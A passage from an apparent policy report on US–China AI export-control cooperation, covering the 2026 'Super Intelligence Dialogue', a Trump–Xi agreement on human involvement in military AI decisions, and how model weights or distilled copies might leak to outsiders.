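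The two governments would therefore need a different aim, such as keeping models that could help make biological weapons away from criminals and terrorists. The United States would probably also have to relax some chip controls in exchange for inspections. Belfield thinks China is unlikely to join because of general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage.

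Recent talks have been more limited. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement, as reported, restricts what either country may export.

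Klyman and Piliero estimate that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so with both inside the controls, few outsiders could train a leading model from scratch. The likeliest outside suppliers would be people and companies passing on what the members had made: an employee with stolen weights, a reseller of model outputs, or a foreign developer publishing a distilled copy. They would resemble Khan more than France in 1974. Export licences would do little to stop them, so the members would have to rely on laboratory security and limits on what their own companies publish.
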